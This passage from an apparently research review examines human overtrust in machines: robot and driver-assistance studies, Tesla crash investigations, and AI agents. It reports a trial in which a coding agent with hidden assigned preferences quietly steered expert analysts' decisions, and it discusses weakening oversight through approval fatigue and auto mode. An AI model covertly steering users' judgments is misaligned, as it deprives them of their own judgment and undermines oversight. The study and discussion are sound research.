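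This trial also shows why correlations between impressions can mislead designers. People who thought the assistant was more multifunctional also tended to rate it as more intelligent, with a standardized coefficient of 0.60. If that link were entirely causal, showing three functions should have raised perceived intelligence by about 0.23, but the estimated effect was 0.13. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out 0.23, but it gives designers little reason to expect that adding functions will make an assistant seem much more intelligent. The link between attributing intelligence to ChatGPT and taking its advice may likewise overstate any causal effect.

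Mao and colleagues divided stated trust into beliefs about ability, integrity and benevolence. Perceived intelligence was associated with all three, most strongly with ability. When they controlled for perceived intelligence, they found that people who saw the assistant as more like a person were more likely to believe it had their interests in mind, but no more likely to believe it was able or honest. That belief might affect whether people let an agent act unsupervised. The trial provides evidence only about stated trust, because nobody in it delegated anything or acted on the assistant's output.

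### Agreeing with wrong answers

Public messages can also change how much of a mind people attribute to a machine. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 people without specialist knowledge of AI to watch either no video or one of three short videos presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. All participants then rated how much they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities.

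People who watched the companion video rated the models' cognitive capacities at an average of 5.00 on a 7-point scale and their emotional capacities at 2.15, compared with 4.47 and 1.62 for everyone else. But they reported significantly less trust in the models' outputs than people who watched the tool video, with an average of 4.31 compared with 4.77.

Nine months later, the researchers tested whether the videos affected reliance. Another 604 people watched a video or no video, then answered eight hard factual questions, each with two options and a response from a fictitious language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones came with a self-contradictory explanation, such as that people can dive at a sunken city but the government has banned diving there.

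The companion video again raised mind attribution, but it did not change how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The rate was between 74% and 77% in all four groups. People agreed with 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The 80% figure is an over-reliance rate in the simple sense used earlier, but it probably exaggerates Theta's influence. Participants didn't answer on their own first, so the figure includes people who already believed the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that these mistaken beliefs explain why participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong.

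People agreed with 85% of the consistent responses and 62% of the self-contradictory ones. Those who had watched the machine video agreed with 57% of the self-contradictory ones. The researchers take this as a sign that describing a model as a machine may keep people alert. Theta's self-contradictory responses were right as often as its consistent ones, however, so the extra caution may have led people to reject right answers as well as wrong ones. Participants' accuracy was about 45% with both kinds of response. The caution would be useful with an assistant whose contradictions reveal its errors. The main analysis did not test whether any video changed agreement with wrong answers specifically.

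In Colombatto and colleagues' study, people who attributed more cognitive capacity to language models agreed with Theta more often. The odds of agreement were about 18% higher for each additional point on the scale. Attributed emotional capacity did not predict agreement. This exploratory analysis combined right and wrong answers. It was also correlational, so it supports a link between attributed intelligence and reliance but doesn't show that one causes the other.

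Using the model also seemed to correct some impressions. Among people who had watched the companion or tool video, those who had already answered questions with Theta's help rated the cognitive capacities of language models lower. Such ratings may change once someone has used a machine for a while. But half of Theta's answers were wrong, far more than people would usually encounter.

### Lasting dependence

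Everyone in these experiments used the machine only briefly, so the results cannot show whether human-like design makes people depend on it over months. Freire and colleagues consider it plausible that a name, a voice or first-person language encourages people to treat a system as a competent partner and hand over more of their thinking. But they caution that no one has yet established that such design causes lasting cognitive dependence, and they call for controlled studies that follow people over time.

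Other evidence in the review also doesn't show whether human-like cues lead people to rely on machines too much. Shaw and Nave studied people who adopt AI answers with little scrutiny, but their experiments did not vary human-like cues. In a study of 1,131 users of the companion service Character.AI, Zhang and colleagues found that people with fewer offline relationships were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, and that such use was associated with lower well-being. But people who were already lonely or unhappy may have been more likely to seek out a companion.

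## Overtrust in robots and driver assistance

People can rely too much on a machine that shows no sign of having a mind if it works well most of the time. Someone who keeps checking its output and finding it correct has good reason to check less, but doing so can leave them exposed when the machine is most likely to fail.

### When checking stops seeming worthwhile

Suppose checking a machine's work takes one minute and catches every error, while an uncaught error wastes 60 minutes. Checking then saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 1 in 60, or about 1.7%.

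Suppose also that 95% of tasks are routine and the machine gets 0.5% of them wrong, while the other 5% are unusual and it gets 10% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 1%. Someone who judges by the overall rate will stop checking. But skipping the check on an unusual task loses 6 minutes on average (10% of 60), while the check would take one minute.

| Over 100 tasks | Minutes spent checking | Expected minutes lost to errors | Total |
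|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Check nothing | 0 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Check only the unusual tasks | 5 | 28.5 | 33.5 |

A person who switches from checking everything to checking nothing saves time on average, so experience seems to confirm their decision. They would save more by checking only the unusual tasks, but that requires recognizing those tasks and knowing that the machine handles them badly. In Lee and See's terms, this person's trust is about right on average but lacks specificity.

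Users learn this slowly from experience, because the machine gets an unusual task wrong only about once in every 200 tasks. About 61% of users would see no errors of any kind in their first 50 tasks. Users who have stopped checking may not notice an error when it happens. Researchers call it "complacency" when people monitor automation less closely because it has been reliable.

Machines that infer goals are more likely to misread an unusual goal than a common one, because the unusual goal may have a low starting probability or be missing from the machine's list of possible goals. A user whose robot arm has correctly reached for the red cup for weeks may not be watching when they want something else. This risk follows from how the inference works, but the main experiments on overtrust used other kinds of machine.

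### Trust over four weeks

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine leaving their cat at home with a feeding robot while they went on a 28-day safari. Each day, they chose between a jungle trip, which came with pictures and interesting facts, and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat and call for help if necessary. The cat could survive 2.5 days without food. In the fourth week, the robot failed three days in a row.

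| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

By the end, 64 of the 110 cats (58%) had died. Checking every other day, or 3.5 times a week, would have saved them all. On average, participants started close to that rate but moved away from it as the robot kept working.

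Warnings had little lasting effect. Before the trip, half the participants watched a video of the robot preparing food successfully, and the other half watched it fail. Average trust was 6.5 in the first group and 3.5 in the second, but after a week of successful feeding, the averages were 7.6 and 6.8. Good or bad customer reviews made even less difference. Neither the video nor the reviews significantly changed how often people checked or how many cats died.

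Ullrich and colleagues suggest a general explanation for overtrust. A machine usually operates in the conditions its designers had in mind, so people mostly see it succeed. Each success adds to their trust, until they trust the machine to do more than it can. They then start to use it in harder conditions, where it is more likely to fail. The experiment did not test this last step, because the feeding task never became harder.

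It is also debatable whether participants were wrong to trust the robot. After three weeks of successful feeding, they had little evidence that it would fail, and the researchers had scheduled the failure. If the robot had kept working, the same choices would have looked reasonable. No real cat was at risk, either, although pet owners were not significantly less likely to lose theirs than other people (51% compared with 63%). The study is better evidence that experience outweighs earlier warnings than of how often people would take such risks at home.

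### A robot guide in a smoke-filled corridor

Most of the people in that study relied on a robot that had worked for weeks, but some participants in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) had just seen their robot fail.

In Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), volunteers, most of them college students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the volunteers were reading, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they found the robot lit up and pointing toward an exit at the back of the building. The door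 they had used to enter the building was in another direction and had exit signs.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Only 13 people had seen the robot fail, so the result is still compatible with up to about one person in five ignoring a robot after seeing it fail.

It is less clear that they were wrong to follow it. The robot was pointing to an exit, and a machine built to guide people out of a fire might have information about where the fire is. The robot had got lost on the way to a conference room, but that is only weak evidence that it lacked such information. Robinette and colleagues also ran smaller, exploratory trials. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave by the way they had come in. This is stronger evidence of overtrust,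 but few people took part. The Georgia Tech Research Institute reports 42 volunteers in total, which leaves only 16 for all the additional trials.

The danger was staged. The volunteers did not know what the study was about, but they knew they were in one, and they may have followed the robot because they assumed the researchers would not let it lead them into a fire. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, however, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. If people follow a faulty robot only because they feel safe, those participants should have been the most willing to follow it. But the simulations had no physical robot, so the difference may not be due to the apparent danger.

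The experimenters' authority is harder to rule out. At the start, they had asked the volunteers to follow the robot, and some may have thought the request still applied. The researchers suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. People went where the robot directed them in either case, but the reason matters for predicting whether they would follow it in a building where nobody had told them to.

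### Changing an answer because a robot disagreed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a task with a known right answer. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with them in half of the 12 trials, regardless of whether they were right.

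| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, people's decisions about whether to fire also went against their first judgment in 61.9% of laboratory trials and 66.7% of online trials. The robot's appearance made little difference. Online, people changed 67.9% of their answers when a humanlike robot disagreed and 65.1% when a machine displayed its disagreement as text.

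The researchers never told participants whether an answer was right, so nobody could learn from the robot's mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues point out that people might still have become suspicious of a robot that disagreed with them half the time. But this clue was weak. If a person is right with probability a, a robot is right with probability r, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree with probability

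a(1 − r) + r(1 − a)

A person who is right 72% of the time and a robot that is right 80% of the time would disagree in 37% of trials, or four or five out of 12. The random robot produced six disagreements. Participants could hardly have told these robots apart in such a short session.

The experiment therefore measures how much people trust an unfamiliar machine, not whether they learn from its errors. Participants trusted the robot a lot, even though it had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. But the researchers had introduced it as a partner that would help, so participants had some reason to expect it to do better than chance. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85.

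Participants did not follow the robot blindly. In the laboratory, people who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it. In both experiments, people were also more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one.

Participants may again have simply deferred to authority. Holbrook and colleagues argue against this explanation because people who thought the robot was more intelligent changed their answers more often, which suggests that they trusted its competence. However, participants rated the robot's intelligence after the task, and some may have rated it highly to justify having followed it. The researchers also caution that their task does not resemble real military procedures, and they recommend that future studies include people with relevant expertise.

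### Cadets who doubted a robot's morals

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a command exercise. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then considered a wartime dilemma with five options, which ranged from all the soldiers dying and all the civilians living (about 6 million deaths) to all the civilians dying and all the soldiers living (about 4 million).

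The cadets chose an option, received written advice to minimize total deaths, and chose again. They then received the opposite advice, to minimize civilian deaths, and made a final choice.

Several cadets who had worked with the robot questioned its right to advise them. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others refused to sacrifice civilians whatever the numbers. None of the cadets with a robot adviser said they had simply followed its advice. Even so, after the first advice, they changed their answers about as often (20 of 41, or 49%) as cadets with a human adviser did (10 of 21, or 48%). With such small groups, the true rates could still differ by about 25 percentage points in either direction.

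The effect of the advice did not last. Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer, 28 changed it again after the opposite advice, and 16 ended with their original choice.

These results cannot show over-reliance, because the dilemma has no agreed right answer. The study also had no group that reconsidered the question without advice. Some cadets may have changed their answer because the advice reminded them that one option would lead to fewer deaths, which is a reason to reconsider no matter who points it out. The study does show that people can say they distrust a machine and still change their decisions after it advises them, so what they say about their trust is a poor measure of its influence.

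### Cars that drivers have to supervise

The main evidence of overtrust outside the laboratory comes from partial driving automation, which steers and controls a car's speed but requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over at any time. These systems mostly follow lanes and keep a distance from other cars, so the evidence is about reliance on automation in general, not about intent inference.

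Supervising a car with driver assistance is difficult. Each second of attention takes little effort, but the driver has to keep it up for the whole drive and almost always finds nothing wrong. People who supervise software agents face a similar problem, although they usually have more than a few seconds to catch an error.

On 23 March 2018, a 38-year-old software engineer at Apple was driving a Tesla Model X on a highway in Mountain View, California, on his way to work. He was using Autopilot, which combined automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to traffic. Ahead of him, a paved triangle not meant for traffic separated his lane from an exit ramp on the left. A concrete barrier stood at the far end of the triangle, behind a crash cushion.

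The following timeline comes from *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

| Time before impact | Distance from the crash cushion | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 seconds | 560 feet | Autopilot steered left, toward the triangle |
| 3.9 seconds | 375 feet | Autopilot no longer detected a car ahead and began to accelerate from 62 mph toward the 75 mph the driver had set |
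| 0 seconds | 0 feet | The car hit the crash cushion at 71 mph |

The driver did not brake or steer, and he died in hospital. The car gave no collision warning and did not brake automatically, because its sensors and software were not designed to detect an object like the crash cushion.

A strategy game was open in the foreground on his phone, and the phone's data use was typical of online play. The investigators could not tell whether he was holding the phone. The car detected no force on the steering wheel in the last six seconds, and none for about a third of the time Autopilot was on during the trip.

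The driver knew that Autopilot could fail at this spot. Investigators examined records from 15 days of his morning drives and found two similar incidents, on 27 February and 19 March, in what appeared to be the same area. Each time, the car steered left and he corrected it within two seconds, with his hands on the wheel. In a message to a friend on 19 March, he wrote that Autopilot had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

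Two failures in 15 days is a rate of roughly one in eight, close to the error rate for unusual tasks in the checking example. But the driver already knew from experience which part of the journey was risky. He had not entirely lost the habit of watching, since he caught the second swerve on 19 March even though his phone also recorded the game as active during that day's drive. A mistaken belief about what Autopilot could do therefore does not fully explain the crash, because someone can know where a machine fails and still be looking away when it does.

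Warnings did not prevent this. The owner's manual contained more than 50 warnings about the limits of Autopilot's features, and drivers got a reminder to keep their hands on the wheel every time they switched Autopilot on. In the conditions of the crash, the first visual alert would have come only after three minutes with no force detected on the wheel. At 65 mph, a car travels more than three miles in that time.

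The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was that Autopilot steered into the triangle and the driver did not respond, because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. It also blamed the car's poor monitoring of his attention. The driver would most likely have survived if the crash cushion had been working, but another car had crushed it 11 days earlier and nobody had repaired it.

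### What the crash record can show

The NTSB cited over-reliance in three other crashes involving Autopilot. In Williston, Florida, in 2016, a car drove under a truck that was turning across its path. Almost three years later, in Delray Beach, Florida, another car drove under a truck that was crossing the highway. Both car drivers died, and the NTSB also blamed the truck drivers for failing to give way. In Culver City, California, in January 2018, the car in front of a Tesla changed lanes to avoid a parked fire truck. The Tesla accelerated and hit the truck at 31 mph, but its driver reported no injuries.

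These investigations establish what happened in unusual detail, but they cannot show how often drivers rely on such systems too much, because nobody investigates the trips where a driver looked away and nothing happened. Investigators also have to infer over-reliance from a driver's failure to respond, which could have other causes.

Comparing crash rates does not answer the question either. According to Ullrich and colleagues, Tesla said after the Williston crash that it was the first fatal one in 200 million kilometres driven with Autopilot, compared with an average of one every 150 million kilometres for human drivers. One death is too little data for a precise estimate of the true rate, which could be anywhere from about one in 36 million kilometres to one in 8 billion. Even if partial automation prevented more crashes than it caused, some drivers might still die because they had stopped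 watching. Similarly, in the checking example, a person who checks nothing does better than one who checks everything, but still loses time on every unusual task.

A crash with driver assistance switched on may have nothing to do with over-reliance. In Texas, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

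### Regulators and recalls

The NTSB can only make recommendations. In 2017, it asked Tesla to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for and to find a better way to detect whether drivers were paying attention. By 2020, it had classified Tesla's response to both requests as unacceptable. In its report on Mountain View, the NTSB also criticized the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, for waiting for problems to occur before acting.

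In December 2023, after an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add alerts and controls meant to keep drivers attentive while using Autopilot. The following April, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether these changes were enough, because some cars had crashed after receiving them.

NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Tesla system that can follow a route through city streets. The driver still has to supervise it, despite its name. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD crashes in poor visibility, and on 18 March 2026 it upgraded this to a fuller engineering analysis, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and is a step that typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

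NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can detect when glare, fog or dust is impairing its cameras, and whether it warns the driver in time. The agency counted nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. Briefly's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is on the cusp of a recall* quotes the agency's finding that the system did not detect the conditions or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred". Tesla has developed an update, but it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

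A reliable alert would tell drivers when they were in the unusual situations where checking matters most. Without one, they have to notice that the cameras' view has become poor, or judge by how the car has performed on other trips. A late alert helps little, because a driver who has been looking away needs time to understand the situation before reacting.

NHTSA is also examining what Tesla told drivers. In July 2026, it asked the company whether 15 marketing statements implied that the system was more automated than it was, according to ifeng's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). One was a claim that FSD could drive in a blizzard. The agency also asked about a 2024 change that turned the alert for impaired cameras from red to yellow and removed its sound.

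Marketing can create overtrust before a driver has used the system. Ullrich and colleagues describe a driver in China who hit a parked car while using Autopilot and said that Tesla's promotion had led him to think he had bought a self-driving car. In the Mountain View case, by contrast, the driver had seen the system fail and knew he was supposed to keep his hands on the wheel.

In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation after reports that cars using FSD had broken traffic laws. It covers 2.88 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. A driver watching the lights might have prevented some of these crashes, but might also have expected the car to stop until it was too late to brake.

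Outsiders often cannot tell which of these happened, because Tesla withholds parts of its crash reports. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) describes two cases in which Teslas had stopped in a lane of moving traffic with driver assistance on, for reasons the company had redacted. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported further deaths in November 2026 and raised the same problem of redacted records. These reports show that a system was on, but not what the driver was doing or whether they had time to respond.

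### Cars with no one to supervise them

Testing a self-driving car can also depend on a person who has little to do. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's developmental system was meant to drive without help, but an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene if necessary. She had been streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB lists inadequate measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Supervising the car was her job, so the problem extends beyond ordinary drivers who misunderstand what they have bought.

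Driverless cars remove this task from the people inside. Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes that the car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Passengers have no way to take over, so they cannot fail to do so at the right moment, but they can still overtrust the car by riding in it when it is less safe than they think.

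In a driverless car, the passengers' attention no longer serves as a safeguard, so the car has to be reliable enough without it. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless cars, including the Cybercab, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records no crashes. The driver of a partially automated car would be expected to notice the speeding and slow down, but a Cybercab passenger who noticed it would have no brake pedal.

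## Deference to AI agents and loss of skill

People who hand a task to an AI agent usually still approve the result, but they follow the work less closely than if they did it themselves. Someone who analyses data by hand makes a decision at almost every step and has many chances to notice an odd number. If they give the analysis to an agent, they see a few requests for permission, a stream of text that moves faster than they can read, and a result.

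An agent's work also tends to look finished. When people write a program themselves, many of their mistakes stop it from running. An agent usually keeps going until the program runs, so the remaining mistakes are harder to see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

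An agent's finished work also contains choices that the person never made. To find out whether a training course helped, for example, the agent has to decide how to measure the benefit and whom to compare the trainees with. Several choices may be defensible, so a reviewer who looks only for mistakes will find nothing wrong.

### Analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested who makes such choices when experts work with an agent. Anthropic, which makes the agent, summarized the trial in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). The participants were 50 analysts who specialized in causal inference, or working out from data whether one thing caused another. They had passed a test on the subject, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

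Each analyst spent about an hour with the coding agent Claude Code on a problem from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidized an advisory service, and about 40% of its members had enrolled. Its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it, and would extend it if the service raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. The board had not defined productivity, so the analysts had to choose a definition and settle three other questions of method.

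| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | By how much each group changed after enrolment began | By their levels, with statistical adjustment |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms only | All members |
| How to weight the farms | Equally | By how much they produce |

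Either option was defensible each time, but the choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour. A fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know that the agent had an assigned side.

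They chose the agent's option on 86% of the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They therefore chose an option about 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (86% compared with 14%). The researchers had registered four effects to measure.

| What the agent's preference might change | Effect | p-value |
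|---|---|---|
| The option chosen on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Whether people who had already taken a side switched | +53 points | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Whether people recommended a policy at odds with their own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |

Participants who had taken a side dropped it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and about 7% of the time when it agreed. But the agent gave its view first on 77% of the decisions, so participants usually had no side to drop. On 39% of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

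The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was not statistically significant. With so few participants, the result is compatible with anything from almost no effect to one of about 35 points. But the agent had already influenced the analysis behind the recommendation. In an exploratory calculation, the preferences assigned to the agent on the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

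Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Not mentioning the agent is weaker evidence that they were unaware of its influence than it may seem, because people asked to justify a decision normally give their reasons, not their sources. Herdagdelen and colleagues could not tell whether participants had been persuaded or had just gone along with the agent. But nobody suspected that the agent's position was assigned, and those who followed it every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

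Experts can also be influenced without noticing when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment that manipulated the asking prices on property listings. The prices swayed estate agents with an average of seven to nine years of experience as much as they swayed students, but the agents mostly denied being influenced, while the students admitted it.

In the farming trial, research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence either, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). But fifty people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from experience. The participants were also new to farming, and nearly a third had worked in data analysis for two years or less.

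Working with the agent seemed to help. Only 6% of these analyses had serious flaws in method or code, and their median time was 65 minutes. For another 11 analysts who worked without AI, the figures were 55% and 90 minutes. But those 11 had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed in other ways, and 55% of them is only six people.

The trial used one task with invented data, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. The main objection is that ordinary agents, unlike the one in the trial, are not told to take sides. But when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it still chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ordinary agents may therefore have preferences too, and these would be much the same for every user.

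### Whether this counts as over-reliance

Neither answer was wrong on these four decisions, so the earlier table for counting over-reliance and under-reliance cannot be filled in, as Herdagdelen and colleagues also point out.

One could conclude that nothing went wrong, because somebody had to pick an option, the agent's arguments were honest, and the participants had no special knowledge of farms. If the options were equally good, it made sense to take the one the agent suggested.

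But these two approaches could lead to different recommendations. Whether the cooperative should care more about its land or its costs depends on what its members want, which can't be learned from a coin flip. A lack of opinion also doesn't easily explain why participants were willing to switch. They may have had good reason to change their minds after hearing the agent's argument, but the agent would have argued just as well for the other side if the coin had landed differently. On most decisions, participants heard the argument for only one side.

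People who rely on an expert's report may also assume that the expert reached the conclusion independently. If analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four decisions, two of them would agree on all four about 6% of the time. If both used an agent with the same preferences, and each followed it 86% of the time, this would rise to about 33%. A board that hired two analysts as a check on each other could mistake this agreement for confirmation.

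Deference is therefore a better word than over-reliance for what happened in the trial. The board probably got a competent analysis, but if it was paying for the analysts' own judgment on the open questions, most of what it got was the result of coin flips. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, makes the related point that an analysis can look sound while depending on judgment calls its author barely considered. Asking the author how much they relied on AI would not reveal this.

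### Finishing a task without understanding it

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which some answers were clearly wrong. They watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while working with a coding agent. The group had five each of data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. Everyone used the same model and had 30 minutes. The company had given the same task to applicants for data science jobs, who had several days and no AI.

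Participants had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data described how employees worked but did not record who had left. Participants were told this, and they had to create a substitute for the missing information and explain what the results could show.

In the researchers' own trials, an agent given only the instructions made an error called label leakage. For example, it might label employees with long hours and few meetings as having left, then train a model to predict departures from hours and meetings. The model would be more than 90% accurate because it had learned the agent's own rule, but it would provide no information about real departures. Of the 15 participants who presented a trained model, 11 presented one with this problem.

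The researchers scored each notebook (a document that combines code, results and text) for completeness and validity. They also asked participants five questions about what they had built, such as how it defined leaving. They distinguished experts from novices by participants' ratings of their own data science experience and skills, not by job title.

| | 8 experts | 12 novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and produced example results | 2 | 6 |
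| Average validity score | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding score | 51% | 22% |

Participants who delegated more work completed more of it, but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often resisted this by breaking the problem into parts and questioning the agent's output. The four participants who both steered the method themselves and reviewed the results critically were all experts.

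The seven people who understood their work best had notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the 11 who understood it least. Two designers completed their notebooks but could not answer any of the questions about them, while a data scientist who answered every question had finished only an eighth of the task. The data scientist said of working with agents, "If you start with the AI, you keep relying on it."

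Expertise did not guarantee understanding. Three of the eight experts scored zero, including one who divided the work among three agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Three experts and five novices could not say whether the original data recorded who had left, although the instructions included this information.

Participants who said beforehand that they trusted AI with such tasks were more confident in the result (a correlation of 0.68), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. People's stated willingness to delegate was only weakly related to how much they delegated.

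The 30-minute limit probably exaggerates the conflict between finishing and understanding, because with several days the experts could have checked the agent's work and still finished. The validity comparison includes only 17 notebooks because three others contained too little to score. Ma and colleagues present all their results as hypotheses for larger studies to test. The study still gives a reason to doubt that another AI system could do the checking instead. The researchers used a language model to draft the scores, and most of their corrections were in the category where it sometimes missed label leakage.

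### How people supervise agents as they gain experience

In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of real Claude Code sessions, which can show what people do once they are used to an agent in a way that a two-hour laboratory study cannot. By default, the agent asks for permission before it acts, but users can let it act without asking. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. Among people who had used it for about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%, while the share of turns in which they interrupted the agent rose from about 5% to about 9%, according to Blockchain News.

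The first change looks like complacency, as in the experiment with the cat-feeding robot. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineers describe a similar "approval fatigue", in which constant requests lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The second change suggests more efficient supervision. Someone who approves every command may spend their attention on hundreds of safe ones, where checking each one takes more effort than it saves, as in the earlier example of routine and unusual tasks. An experienced user can let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* repeats Anthropic's own summary, which favours this reading and describes experienced users as intervening "only when needed".

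The data do not show whether experienced users intervene when needed, because that would require knowing which actions were mistakes. A simpler explanation for the rise in interruptions is that a user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing permission, but once the agent no longer asks, the user can stop it only by interrupting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. People who disliked working with the agent would mostly have given up before 750 sessions, so the experienced group may have been more willing to trust it from the start. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, adds that part of the increase may reflect users changing the default setting to suit themselves as they learn the product.

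Approval rates have the same weakness. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user should refuse ten, a user approving at that rate refuses 30, which could include all ten or none of them.

Anthropic has since made an automatic mode the default on most of its plans, so users no longer approve each action. It says this mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. If so, people were catching few problems by hand, as one would expect if they had stopped reading the requests, and they have good reason to spend their attention elsewhere. The company also says that business customers who adopted the mode produced about 25% more proposed code changes, but those customers may already have been the most productive, and a count of changes does not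 measure their quality.

The agent makes these requests when it needs permission to run a command or change a file. Choosing yield per hectare over yield per unit of cost would not trigger one, so reviewing the requests carefully or checking them automatically would not have drawn the analysts' attention to the choices that decided their results.

### What happens to skill

Reviewing an agent's choices requires knowing the work well enough to imagine doing it differently. If people lose that knowledge because the agent does the work, their reviews will get worse even if they try just as hard. Detecting such a gradual change requires measuring what people can do without the agent. Incident reports, which Wang and colleagues sorted into categories that include dependency, are of little use for this.

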